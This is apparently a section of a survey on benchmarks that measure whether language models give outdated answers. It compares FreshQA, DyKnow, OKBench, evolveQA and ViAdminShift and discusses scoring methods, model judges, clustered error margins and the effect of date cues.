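The Temporal Alignment Gap can hide scoring errors that cancel out. Llama-3-8B's gap on TriviaQA was zero, because its accuracy was 28.7% against both sets of answers. Yet the benchmark marked a current answer wrong on 11.2% of the questions, and for the gap to be zero, it must have credited an outdated answer equally often. These errors are serious in a test of stale answers, because the scoring counts the stale answer as current and the current one as a mistake.

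### Keeping the answers current

One remedy is to have people refresh the benchmark. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two benchmarks that people update every week. FreshQA keeps a fixed set of about 600 questions, and its maintainers update the answers. RealTime QA takes around 30 new questions each week from news quizzes. Human checks should catch many errors that a program would miss, but each benchmark depends on one team continuing the work. RealTime QA's weekly sets are also so small that a model that can answer half of all such questions could score anywhere from about 32% to 68% in a given week by chance.

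*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) looks up the answers in Wikidata on the day of the test instead of using a fixed answer key. Its 130 questions cover political leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of organizations. For each question, a program fetches the current value and all earlier ones, with their dates. If Ronaldo's entry lists Al Nassr from 2023 and Juventus from 2018 to 2021, the program labels "Al Nassr" correct and "Juventus" outdated. It labels an answer irrelevant if it is not on the list, such as "the Lakers".

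Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted a fact as correct if any of the three answers was current. GPT-4 gave a current answer for 80% of the facts and at best an outdated one for 13%, compared with 57% and 35% for ChatGPT. The dates of the answers are also a rough check on a model's cutoff. ChatGPT's most recent answers dated from 2021 and GPT-4's from 2022 and 2023, which agrees with the cutoffs OpenAI had stated.

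Looking up the answers saves work, but any error or delay in Wikidata carries over into the scoring, and the test stays current only if researchers repeat the lookup each time they run it. The published results use answers fetched on 18 December 2023, even for models released in 2024. Someone who took office in January 2024 would not be on that list, so the program would label a correct new name irrelevant. This probably made little difference for the models in the study, whose knowledge mostly ended earlier, but it would matter for a newer model.

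Li and colleagues' system builds a new benchmark whenever someone runs it. It collects news articles from the past 24 hours. GPT-4.1 then writes multiple-choice questions about them and rejects unclear ones. A run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $4.21. Reviewers judged 92% of 200 sampled questions to be clear, and every answer they checked matched its article.

However, a recent article can contain old facts. One question asked for the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was 1957. Gemma-3-27B answered 54% of the March questions correctly without any articles, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues explain that many news stories had been running for months, so a model could use what it already knew. The method keeps the gold answers up to date but doesn't ensure that the facts changed after a model's cutoff. It also can't measure how often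 a model gives an outdated answer, because the questions don't come with the old answers.

The simplest alternative is to leave a benchmark unchanged and state its date clearly. *LiveSearchBench* ties each set of questions to two named Wikidata snapshots and records a digital fingerprint of the data, so anyone can check where an answer came from and repeat the test exactly. But the answers are guaranteed only as of the later snapshot's date. If a model with web search took the August 2025 test a year later, it might find a newer answer and be marked wrong.

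| Benchmark | Questions | Gold answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---:|
| FreshQA | Fixed | People update them weekly | About 600 |
| RealTime QA | New every week | Set when people write the question | About 30 a week |
| *DyKnow* | Fixed | Program looks them up in Wikidata | 130 |
| *OKBench* | New on every run | Taken from that day's news | About 2,000 a run |
| *LiveSearchBench* | Fixed for each version | Taken from a dated snapshot | 300 a version |

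### Freshness and comparability

Frequent changes to a benchmark make its results harder to compare. Suppose one model scores 60% on a version from March and another scores 55% on a version from September. The second model may know less, or the September questions may be harder. Running both models on both versions would separate these explanations, but it doubles the number of test runs and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws one of the models.

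Li and colleagues deal with part of this problem by giving every version a signature that records the date and time, the model that wrote the questions, its settings and a random identifier. They ask researchers to report the signature and share the questions, so that others can test new models on the same set. This allows results to be compared, but the questions are no longer fresh when they are reused.

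If a benchmark keeps its questions and updates only the reference answers, a model's closed-book score will fall over time as more of the model's answers go out of date. This fall is useful information about the model, but it makes a score from January hard to compare with another model's score from July. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by saving every response and recording the start and end dates of each reference answer. They can then score both models' responses against the facts as they stood on any one day. Re-scoring works less well for models with web search, because their responses depend on what was online when they ran.

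How often a benchmark needs updating depends on how quickly the answers to its questions change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers should change, from within an hour to never. The name of the US president belongs in the class for answers that change every few years. The dataset also marks 1,121 questions whose answers change at a rate that depends on the situation. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but not between them.

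These classes could help a builder set an expiry date for each gold answer. If answers last four years on average and change at random times, about 12% will be out of date after six months. If they last one year on average, about 39% will be. Real changes are often less random. Football transfers, for example, cluster in the summer and in January, so updating those answers after each transfer period makes more sense than updating them at equal intervals.

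The classes are estimates. Piryani and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify each question thirteen times and kept the most common label, but they did not measure how often the answers had changed in the past. In a sample of 240 questions, human judges chose the same class 76% of the time. Such a label can suggest when to recheck an answer, but it can't show that the answer is still right. For the kinds of fact that most of these benchmarks use, builders could measure how often answers change from the start and end dates in Wikidata.

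## How does scoring tell a stale answer from an ordinary mistake?

Accuracy doesn't distinguish stale answers from ordinary mistakes. If Model A and Model B each get 10 of 100 questions about changed facts right, they have the same accuracy, even if Model A gives the old answer 70 times and Model B gives it 10 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current answers | 10 | 10 |
| Old answers | 70 | 10 |
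| Other wrong answers | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 10% | 10% |
| Stale share of all answers | 70% | 10% |
| Stale share of errors | 70/90 = 78% | 10/90 = 11% |

Model A had learned most of these facts before they changed. Model B seems to have learned few of them, so it would probably have done badly even if nothing had changed.

The stale share of all answers measures how often a user receives an old answer. The stale share of errors is the fraction of a model's mistakes that are old answers, and it can be high even for a model that makes few mistakes. For example, a model that gives 90 current answers, nine old ones and one invented one has a 90% stale share of errors. That is higher than Model A's share, but this model gives users old answers far less often.

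Real models can differ in the same way. Elbadry and colleagues asked six models who held an office or owned a company in a given year. They assigned the same June 2024 cutoff to two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which made almost the same number of errors on facts that had changed since then (262 and 263). Gemma named a former office holder or owner in 127 of its errors (48%), and Qwen did so in 37 (14%).

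### Why the old answers must be stored

A program can recognize an old answer only if the benchmark includes it. *TemporalWiki* and *LiveSearchBench* don't include old answers, so their scoring can't tell a stale answer from an ordinary mistake.

To identify stale answers, a benchmark needs to store earlier answers as well as the one that was right at the cutoff. Across the six models, 850 wrong answers on changed facts named a past holder, and in 454 of them, that person or company had already been replaced before the model's cutoff. A benchmark with one old answer per question would have counted many of these as ordinary mistakes, so Elbadry and colleagues stored the full list of holders. Such lists can have gaps, so an answer that matches no entry may still name a real former holder.

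### Answers that don't fit one label

Many responses are longer than a name. The table shows one reasonable way to label responses to the question about Messi's club.

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| "Club Internacional de Fútbol Miami" | Current |
| "Inter Miami, but check, since players move" | Current, with a warning |
| "He left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami" | Current |
| "Paris Saint-Germain, though he may have moved since" | Stale, with a warning |
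| "Either Paris Saint-Germain or Inter Miami" | Both |
| "I don't know" | Refusal |
| "Real Madrid" | Other mistake |

In principle, a scorer goes by the answer the response settles on. A program can't easily do this, so it may use word order instead, as *ViAdminShift* does when an answer names both an old and a new province. Word order would mislabel the third response in the table, which names the old club first but is correct. Scoring needs a separate "both" label because counting such answers as correct would overstate the model's accuracy, and counting them as stale would ignore that the user has at least seen the new name.

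Refusals lower a model's stale share if they are counted as answers. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gives 20 old answers, its stale share is 20%, but half of the answers it did give were old. A benchmark should report refusals separately. Ouyang and colleagues gave their scoring model the label "Unsure" for refusals, alongside "Correct" and "Harmful". Elbadry and colleagues' program records a refusal only if the response names no known holder, so "I can't be certain, but it was Tom Wolf" counts as naming Wolf.

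To recognize other names for the right answer, a scorer needs a list of accepted forms or a rule for partial matches. Elbadry and colleagues' program looks first for the full name, then for distinctive words in it, then for the last name and finally for single words. An ambiguous result counts as no match, so a short but correct answer like "Trudeau", which could mean either of two Canadian prime ministers, might be counted as invented.

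### Exact matching, rules and model judges

Exact matching accepts a response only if it matches a stored answer word for word, usually after a program has removed capitals and punctuation. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it rejects "He plays for Inter Miami" when the stored answer is "Inter Miami". A looser version accepts any response that contains the stored answer, so a response that names both the old club and the new one matches both the stale answer and the current one.

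The choice of scoring method matters most when correct answers are rare. Wallat and colleagues scored the same closed-book answers with a looser text match and with Flan-T5-XXL, a language model that judged whether each answer was acceptable. For Gemma-3-4B, switching from the text match to the judge raised measured accuracy from 31.0% to 37.0% on unchanged facts and more than doubled it on changed ones, from 2.4% to 6.4%. Both methods agreed with people more than 90% of the time. But on changed facts, a program that rejected every answer would also have agreed with either method more than 90% of the time for six of the seven models. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a method correctly identifies the few current answers.

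Two papers on other subjects give more detail about model judges. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests knowledge of obscure facts, used GPT-5.6-Sol to sort responses into three categories. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a model to judge GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The table compares how well the two judges agreed with people. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance.

| Work | Method | Agreement with people | Kappa |
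|---|---|---:|---:|
| *ViAdminShift* | Rules | 92–93% | 0.89–0.91 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 90–93% | 0.82–0.88 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Model as judge | 88.3% | – |

The rules did about as well as the judge, though they only had to recognize the names of Vietnamese provinces. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge was nearly always stricter than people when they disagreed. Of all the answers, it rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 62.1% by the judge's scoring and 72.0% by people's.

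Changed facts are also hard to score because the judge's own knowledge may be out of date. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges instructed to compare responses with a gold answer would still follow it when it was replaced with a wrong one. On questions from FreshQA, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible answer. The most common failure was for a judge to reject a response that matched the gold answer it had received.

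A new club is usually a plausible replacement for an old one, so the smaller drop is the better guide for changed facts. Lee and colleagues also found the problem was smaller on fast-changing facts, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.4 points on FreshQA. The risk is probably small with a recent judge, but a judge that marks current answers wrong would make models look more outdated than they are. Builders can reduce the risk by choosing a judge whose cutoff is later than the changes in the test.

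Scoring also depends on giving the program the right reference, which *DYNAMICQA*'s code failed to do.

### Three kinds of comparison fact

Benchmark builders have compared changed facts with three kinds of facts whose answers stayed the same. A high score on each kind rules out a different explanation for errors on the changed facts.

| Comparison fact | Example | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
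| Could have changed but didn't | The club of a player who stayed | The model can't answer this kind of question |
| Cannot change | A player's birthplace | The model knows little about these people, or the gold answers have expired |
| Untouched by an event that changed others | A province that a reform left alone | The model assumes that the event changed everything |

Facts that could have changed but didn't, such as those in *EvoWiki*'s stable set, match the changed facts most closely, but the two groups may not be equally well known. For example, players who change clubs may get more news coverage than players who stay. A fact counted as unchanged can also change without anyone noticing, which makes its gold answer wrong. Questions about permanent facts, such as birthplaces, avoid this problem, but they are a different kind of question from those about facts that change.

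Facts that an event left unchanged are most useful when a model's training data covered the event but not its details. Vietnam's 2025 reform merged 52 provinces into 23 and left 11 alone. A model trained only on the news that provinces had merged could guess some of the new ones correctly, but it would also tend to give a new province for places that had stayed in the same one. *ViAdminShift* found this with Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. When the question included a date after the reform, their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points on wards (the smallest local units) whose province had kept its name.

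Seven small models that did not know about the reform show the opposite pattern. They answered 73% to 91% of questions about untouched wards correctly. When both the ward and its province had changed, they were correct at most 1% of the time and gave the old answer 88% to 95% of the time. The high scores on untouched wards are less impressive than they look, because each question named the ward and a model could often answer correctly by repeating that name.

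### evolveQA: changes inside the training period

Most of the benchmarks described so far use changes that happened after a model's cutoff. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead built *evolveQA* from changes that happened before the cutoff, so the training text may contain both the old and the new answer. They used three dated collections of documents: product announcements from Amazon Web Services (AWS), updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) reports on disease outbreaks.

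Claude 3.5 Sonnet found details that recurred across documents with different dates, such as the number of AWS regions offering the search service Kendra, which went from four to five to seven. It wrote a question about each detail and took the answers from the documents. For each model, the researchers discarded documents published after its cutoff, then dropped questions whose answer had not changed by that date. This left 717 questions for a model with an August 2023 cutoff and 922 for one with an August 2024 cutoff. The 922 include 550 about AWS, 203 about Azure and 169 about disease outbreaks.

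For comparison, up to 1,220 questions covered seemingly unchanged facts from the same collections. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each open-ended answer as current, outdated or incorrect. It had no label for refusals, which presumably count as incorrect. The table gives the AWS results as percentages. The stale share of errors is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Unchanged: correct | Changed: current | Changed: outdated | Changed: incorrect | Stale share of errors | Changed: correct in multiple choice |
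|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 46.4 | 27.0 | 50.2 | 22.8 | 69 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 | 44.4 | 22.9 | 51.3 | 25.8 | 67 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.1 | 22.6 | 54.9 | 22.5 | 71 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.8 | 15.9 | 52.5 | 31.6 | 62 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.4 | 29.6 | 42.9 | 27.4 | 61 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7 | 22.9 | 54.7 | 22.5 | 71 | 62.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.5 | 22.2 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 61 | 66.3 |
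| Llama 4 Scout | 31.8 | 17.1 | 51.5 | 31.5 | 62 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 33.1 | 18.5 | 47.6 | 33.8 | 58 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 50 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 34.7 | 21.8 | 46.2 | 32.0 | 59 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 18.8 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 42 | 52.9 |

Gemma 3-4B gave the fewest outdated answers, but only because so many of its answers had never been right. GPT-5-mini also gave relatively few, and more of its answers were current.

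Nakshatri and colleagues report that accuracy was 6 to 31 points lower on changed facts than on unchanged ones. That range fits the AWS and WHO questions, but on Azure questions the largest drop was 27 points, and the two smallest models showed almost none. Llama 3.1-8B got 17.6% of changed Azure facts right and 16.9% of unchanged ones, so its accuracy on Azure was too low for a change to make much difference. Across all three subjects, between 23% and 55% of answers were outdated.

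Some answers labeled outdated in *evolveQA* may still be true, because a later document can add to an earlier answer without replacing it. For example, Kendra has several valid ways of finding out which users may see a document. If a model names only the earliest, the judge might label the answer outdated. The number of Kendra regions is less ambiguous, because each new figure replaces the last.

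People checked 100 questions and found that the fact had changed for 94% of them and that 91.6% of gold answers were correct. The judge's labels were right 95.9% of the time. The reported percentages correspond to three errors in 74 answers, and two of those errors mixed up "outdated" and "incorrect".

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini judge the Claude models' answers, in case Claude Sonnet 4 favoured its own family. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on AWS questions, the outdated share was 59.6% with this judge, up from 50.2%, and the incorrect share was 10.9%, down from 22.8%, while accuracy rose by less than three points. This suggests that judges agree more on which answers are current than on what kind of error a model made, though a difference in the questions may explain part of the shift. The new percentages fit a set of about 265 questions, apparently those on replaced facts, rather than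 the full 486 for that model.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

Question format affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Across the three subjects, models got 53% to 76% of changed facts right in multiple choice, but 12% to 51% when they had to write the answer.

To answer an open-ended question correctly, a model has to produce the new answer rather than anything else it might say, including an old answer that may appear in far more of its training text. A multiple-choice question supplies the new answer, so the model only has to prefer it to a few others. The model can also choose correctly without knowing the fact. For example, if it is asked how many regions a cloud service has and the options are four, five and seven, it could reasonably pick seven because cloud services tend to expand.

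Nakshatri and colleagues took questions to which a model had written an outdated answer and checked which option it chose in the multiple-choice version. On average, models picked the current answer in 45% of these cases for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for disease outbreaks. The researchers conclude that the models often have the newer information but fail to recall it. The AWS and Azure results give this some support, but the outbreak result is weaker evidence because guessing among four options would give 25%.

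Including the old answer among the options also makes a multiple-choice question harder. GPT-4.1-mini answered 47.8% of such AWS questions correctly, compared with 62.8% of all AWS questions. A test with implausible wrong options would overstate how well a model separates new answers from old ones.

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that some models tend to answer yes. On unchanged facts, Gemma 3-4B answered yes to 81% of true statements and 63% of false ones. Nakshatri and colleagues therefore asked about each fact twice, once with a true statement and once with a false one, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would still earn credit a quarter of the time.

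### When one event changes many answers

Calculations of error margins usually treat each question as a separate piece of evidence, but questions about Vietnam's reform can depend on the same fact. A model that has learned that Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City can give the new province for every ward in the old one, while a model that hasn't will probably miss them all. Eighty questions about such wards therefore provide less evidence about a model than 80 questions about unrelated footballers.

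*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard formula for the loss, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of questions in a group, and ρ measures how closely scores within a group are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The error margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. *ViAdminShift*'s main set has 80 wards from 24 old provinces, an average of 3.3 per province. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin is about ±11 points if the scores are unrelated and ±20 points if the model gets either all or none of each province's wards right. The researchers assume a design effect of about 2, which gives a margin of ±15 or 16 points.

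*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate the error from the scores themselves:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of questions, s_{i,c} the score on question *i* in group *c*, and s̄ the average score. The added term compares every pair of questions in the same group. If the scores in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

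This correction needs enough groups to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, below which the calculated error tends to be too small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard intervals also fail in simulations with grouped questions. Scores of zero are especially misleading because resampling the results gives an interval with no width. For a model that gets none of the 80 wards right, the true rate could be as high as 4.5% if the wards are independent, or 14.2% if only the 24 provinces are.

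The same problem can arise whenever answers change together, as when an election replaces a whole cabinet. In *evolveQA*, several questions can concern the same virus or cloud service, and the benchmark's results come from one run of each model. Llama 3.3-70B's 39% accuracy on the 146 outbreak questions it was asked would have a margin of error of about ±8 points even if the questions were independent.

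## When a model gives the old answer, does it lack the new fact?

A model that gives the old answer may lack the new fact, either because the training text didn't cover it or because the model didn't learn it. The model then needs further training or a document that contains the fact. But it may also have learned both facts and still give the old one when someone asks a plain question. In that case, rewording the question may be enough to get the new answer.

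Adding a date to the question helps show whether a model lacks the new fact or has learned it but still gives the old answer. Suppose a model's training text runs to the end of 2024, well after Messi's move to Miami. If the model answers "Paris Saint-Germain" to the plain question but "Inter Miami" when the question begins "As of 2024", it had learned about the transfer. If it answers "Paris Saint-Germain" both times, it probably lacks the new fact, although another wording might still elicit it. Like *evolveQA*, this test needs facts that changed before the model's cutoff. It also needs a check on guessing, because a model can infer from the date that something has changed.

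Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found early evidence that a model can have learned a newer fact and still give the old answer. They took 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, although its training cutoff was September 2022. They then trained the model to give the 2022 answers, using questions it already had some chance of getting right. On questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, even though no question mentioned a date. The extra training had not supplied those answers, so the model must have learned many of them earlier.

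### Office holders in four open models

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* looks for unused facts among its 8,746 changes of office holder. For France's change of president in May 2012, from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande, the plain question is "Who is the head of state of France?" and a dated version is "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two names. With *q* for the plain question and *c* for the date cue, they defined a conflict by two conditions:

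- P(old | q) > P(new | q)
- P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

The old name is more probable without the date, and the new name is much more probable with it. In practice, the researchers accepted any margin in favor of the new name. They averaged the log-probability over each name's tokens to make long and short names comparable.

A model might rank the new name higher without having learned who held the office. The researchers therefore kept a fact for a given model only if the new name, with the date cue, had an average log-probability of at least −3, or about 5% per token. They call such facts recoverable. A name can meet this threshold easily if its beginning makes the rest predictable. For example, a two-token name could pass with a probability of only 0.25% for its first token if the second was almost certain.

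The table shows results for four base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. The last two columns give the share of conflicts in which the new name moved ahead of the old one after the researchers added a short prefix such as "In 2013:" or an instruction to answer with the current fact.

| Model | Recoverable facts | Conflicts among these | Restored by date | Restored by instruction |
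|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% (101) | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% (248) | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% (481) | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% (596) | 80.5% | 19.3% |

The restored shares are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had identified these conflicts using a date cue that reversed the ranking. A second, similar cue was likely to reverse it too.

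Results for the full set of changes suggest that in only a minority of old answers had the model learned the new fact but not used it. Each model preferred the old name for 53% to 54% of the changes, and the "As of" cue reversed about 5% to 14% of those preferences. In the remaining cases, either the model lacked the new fact or the cue was too weak to make the model use it.

The cue also switched some answers from the new name to the old one. The published rates imply that this happened for 1.6% to 2.8% of all changes, compared with 2.4% to 7.3% for switches from old to new. For the smallest model, the two figures were 1.9% and 2.4%, so many of its conflicts may be near-ties that almost any change of wording would reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, switches to the new name were more than twice as common as switches away from it, which is better evidence that the date itself has an effect.

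The "new" name isn't always the current one. Hollande left office in 2017, so for a model trained on text from 2023, both Sarkozy and Hollande are wrong answers to the plain question. A preference for Sarkozy over Hollande shows how the model ranks two former presidents, but not whether it would answer "Emmanuel Macron". The 8,746 changes concern only about 5,450 subjects, so many of them were probably followed by another change.

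The researchers also let the models write their own answers to the test-set questions that showed a conflict. With the date prefix, the models named the newer holder in only 1% to 15% of these cases. They often gave a definition ("The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President") or named someone else. Base models often continue a question in this way, so the result doesn't refute the comparison of probabilities. But it leaves open how often chat assistants give stale answers because they fail to use a newer fact they have learned.

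### Changing and reading the model's internal activity

A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes the next a long list of numbers for every token. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* ran a model on the dated question and saved these numbers for the last token. It then ran the model on the plain question and replaced the numbers at a single layer with the saved ones. At the most effective layer, this reversed the preference for the old name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. Replacing numbers in the first half of the layers had almost no effect.

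This shows where the date's influence reaches the answer. It is less informative about how the model stores the two facts, because copying activity from a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective layer was the last.

In another experiment, the researchers averaged the changes that a date made to these numbers and added that average to the model's activity on plain questions. This reversed 29% to 62% of conflicts. Adding a random change of the same size reversed 18% to 31%, so the direction of the change mattered. The gap was large for Qwen-2.5-7B (62% against 18%) but small for Mistral-7B (29% against 24%). The frequent success of random changes is another sign that many of the conflicts were close.

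In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which questions showed a conflict. When they trained a simple classifier to find such questions from the model's activity, it mostly failed. On subjects it had not seen in training, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen conflict above a randomly chosen non-conflict, and 0.5 is chance. At the threshold the researchers used, the classifier caught 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

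Elbadry and colleagues had more success with a different target. They trained a classifier on six models' internal activity to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, and it reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. A formula based on how often each office had changed hands before the cutoff reached 0.71 on the facts it could handle, while the classifier reached 0.91 on the same facts. The classifier therefore seems to detect more than how often an office changes hands. But a model normally doesn't contain changes made after its cutoff, so the classifier detects facts that may be out of date. It doesn't show whether the model has a newer answer that it isn't using.

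### How ViAdminShift was built

*ViAdminShift* tests chat models on Vietnam's administrative reform of July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards (including rural communes) with 3,321. An official table lists which old wards went into each new one, so the right answers don't depend on judgment.

The researchers checked this table against a separately compiled one, which agreed on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. They settled disagreements by reading the legal resolutions, which led them to correct three ward codes and add one missing pair. They checked 53 entries and answers by hand and found no errors. With an AI model's help, they also wrote separate audit code that recalculated the answers to almost all the other items.

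The researchers used fixed templates to turn the table into 7,995 questions, 5,320 of them multiple choice. Some ask about whole provinces, and others ask which province a ward is in, what the ward is now called, or how to rewrite an old address. For most questions whose answer changed, the dataset also records the old answer. In 779 questions about renamed wards, the new name already appears in the old address. A model could copy it, so the researchers left these questions out of their analysis by question type.

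The benchmark includes 2,281 passages that describe the country before or after the reform. For provinces and districts, the researchers took excerpts from Vietnamese Wikipedia, using a revision from before 12 June 2025 that did not yet describe the reform and one from the second half of the year. Most wards have no article, so 1,279 of the passages are short texts generated from the tables. These generated texts are tidier than ordinary web pages, which probably makes the questions that come with passages too easy.

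### Who knows the reform, and who uses it

For the main experiment, the researchers asked 67 models about wards whose old province had become part of a province with a different name. A typical question was which province Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, is in. The answer is now Ho Chi Minh City. Each question had three versions: one with no cue, one beginning "As of" with a month after the reform, and one beginning "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units".

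A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of these wards when the question named the reform. The researchers set this rule before scoring the final test. Twenty models passed. The true number may be higher, because this count excludes three models that returned too many empty answers, two of which would otherwise have passed.

For most of the other models, the simplest explanation is that they lack the new fact. Of the 26 models the researchers ran on their own machines, only Muse-Glimmer-30B passed. The others gave the new province for at most 5% of the wards, whatever the cue.

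The 20 models that had learned about the reform often failed to apply it. Without a cue, 14 of them named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. The other six were Muse-Glimmer (55%), Claude Opus 5.5 (52%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (51%), Grok-4.7 (41%), Tencent HY4 (29%) and GPT-6-Luna (24%). Muse-Glimmer had an advantage because its standard prompt includes today's date. Without that date, its score fell to 9%. When the question included a date, six of the 20 models reached 100%.

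Counting only answers that give the new province alone makes some models look more outdated than they are. Without a cue, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one. The researchers therefore also counted "old-only" answers, which give no sign that anything has changed. Across the 14 models, the share of old-only answers ranged from 14% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 100%.

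A model can also know only part of the reform. For the same address, it may know the new province but not give it, and not know the new ward. GPT-6 always named the right new province when asked directly about the 29 absorbed provinces, even without a cue, but it was among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province for a ward inside one of them. It knew less about the new wards, giving the right one for 40% of renamed wards when the question named the reform, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could name the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards but the new ward for at most 4%.

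### Where the date has to go

Users rarely write "As of November 2026" in a question. Developers more often put today's date in the system prompt or let the model look it up with a tool. The researchers compared these options on 80 wards, this time leaving the old province out of the question. Without a date, 78% to 100% of each model's answers in their main comparison were old-only. The table shows the share of old-only answers when the models were given a date or could look it up. Reasoning means the model works through the problem in text before it answers.

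| Where the model gets the date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt ("Today is …") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Question ("As of …") | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |
| Tool result or earlier message | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, the only model tested |

The date had the most effect when it was placed in the question. For GPT-6 without reasoning, replacing today's date in the system prompt with an "As of" date in the question cut answers that gave only the old fact by 74 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the wording, since "As of" specifies the period the question is about, while "Today is" gives the current date. But moving the same "Today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question also helped six of eight models. Putting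 the "As of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three models and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse.

A tool for checking the date made little difference when the models answered without reasoning. When the researchers offered the tool but didn't tell the models to use it, five of the six never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and still gave the old province each time.

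Reasoning helped models apply a date, but didn't make them answer according to the reform when the question had no date. When the question included the date, reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score from 20% to 94% on the earlier set of wards. Without a date, reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 51% to 9%, partly because the model then often named both provinces, with the old one first.

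The researchers designed the placement tests after seeing their first results and ran most of them once. In repeated runs of the main questions, a model's overall score varied by up to 10 points. Adding a neutral system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", changed some scores by as much as 45 points. Small differences between placements therefore mean little, but variation between runs is too small to explain the gap for GPT-6.

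A finding by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, may help explain the weak effect of the system prompt. They compared the year that a model states with the year that its grammar implies. For example, continuing "In 2024 there" with "was" treats 2024 as past, while "will" treats it as future. After training with system prompts that set the current year anywhere from 1900 to 2250, a small model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. In nine models of various sizes from two other families, the tenses matched at most 53.3% of the time. A model can evidently repeat a date without adjusting everything that depends on it. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for facts about provinces, but the study tested only grammar.

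Dates in system prompts also complicate tests that are meant to have no date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that some models receive the current date in a system prompt that users can't control, and that changing the date alters scores even in mathematics and programming. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined eleven evaluation software packages and found that none fixed this date. In the Vietnamese study, GPT-5.5 gave the current date correctly in all seven checks, although the researchers had not supplied it. It still gave only the old province for every ward when the question had no cue. A hidden date could make a model seem to use new facts by default, as Muse-Glimmer did, so a careful test has to include a check for one.

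### Old and new passages together

For a sample of 1,262 questions, the researchers also gave 12 models passages about the relevant units. Seven were small models that lacked information about the reform, and five had it. When a small model received only the new passage, 2% to 19% of its answers were outdated. When it received old and new passages of the same kind, the share was 14% to 30%. Adding a date to each passage reduced that share by at most 4 percentage points. In these cases the new fact was in the prompt, so its absence from the training text can't fully explain the old answers.

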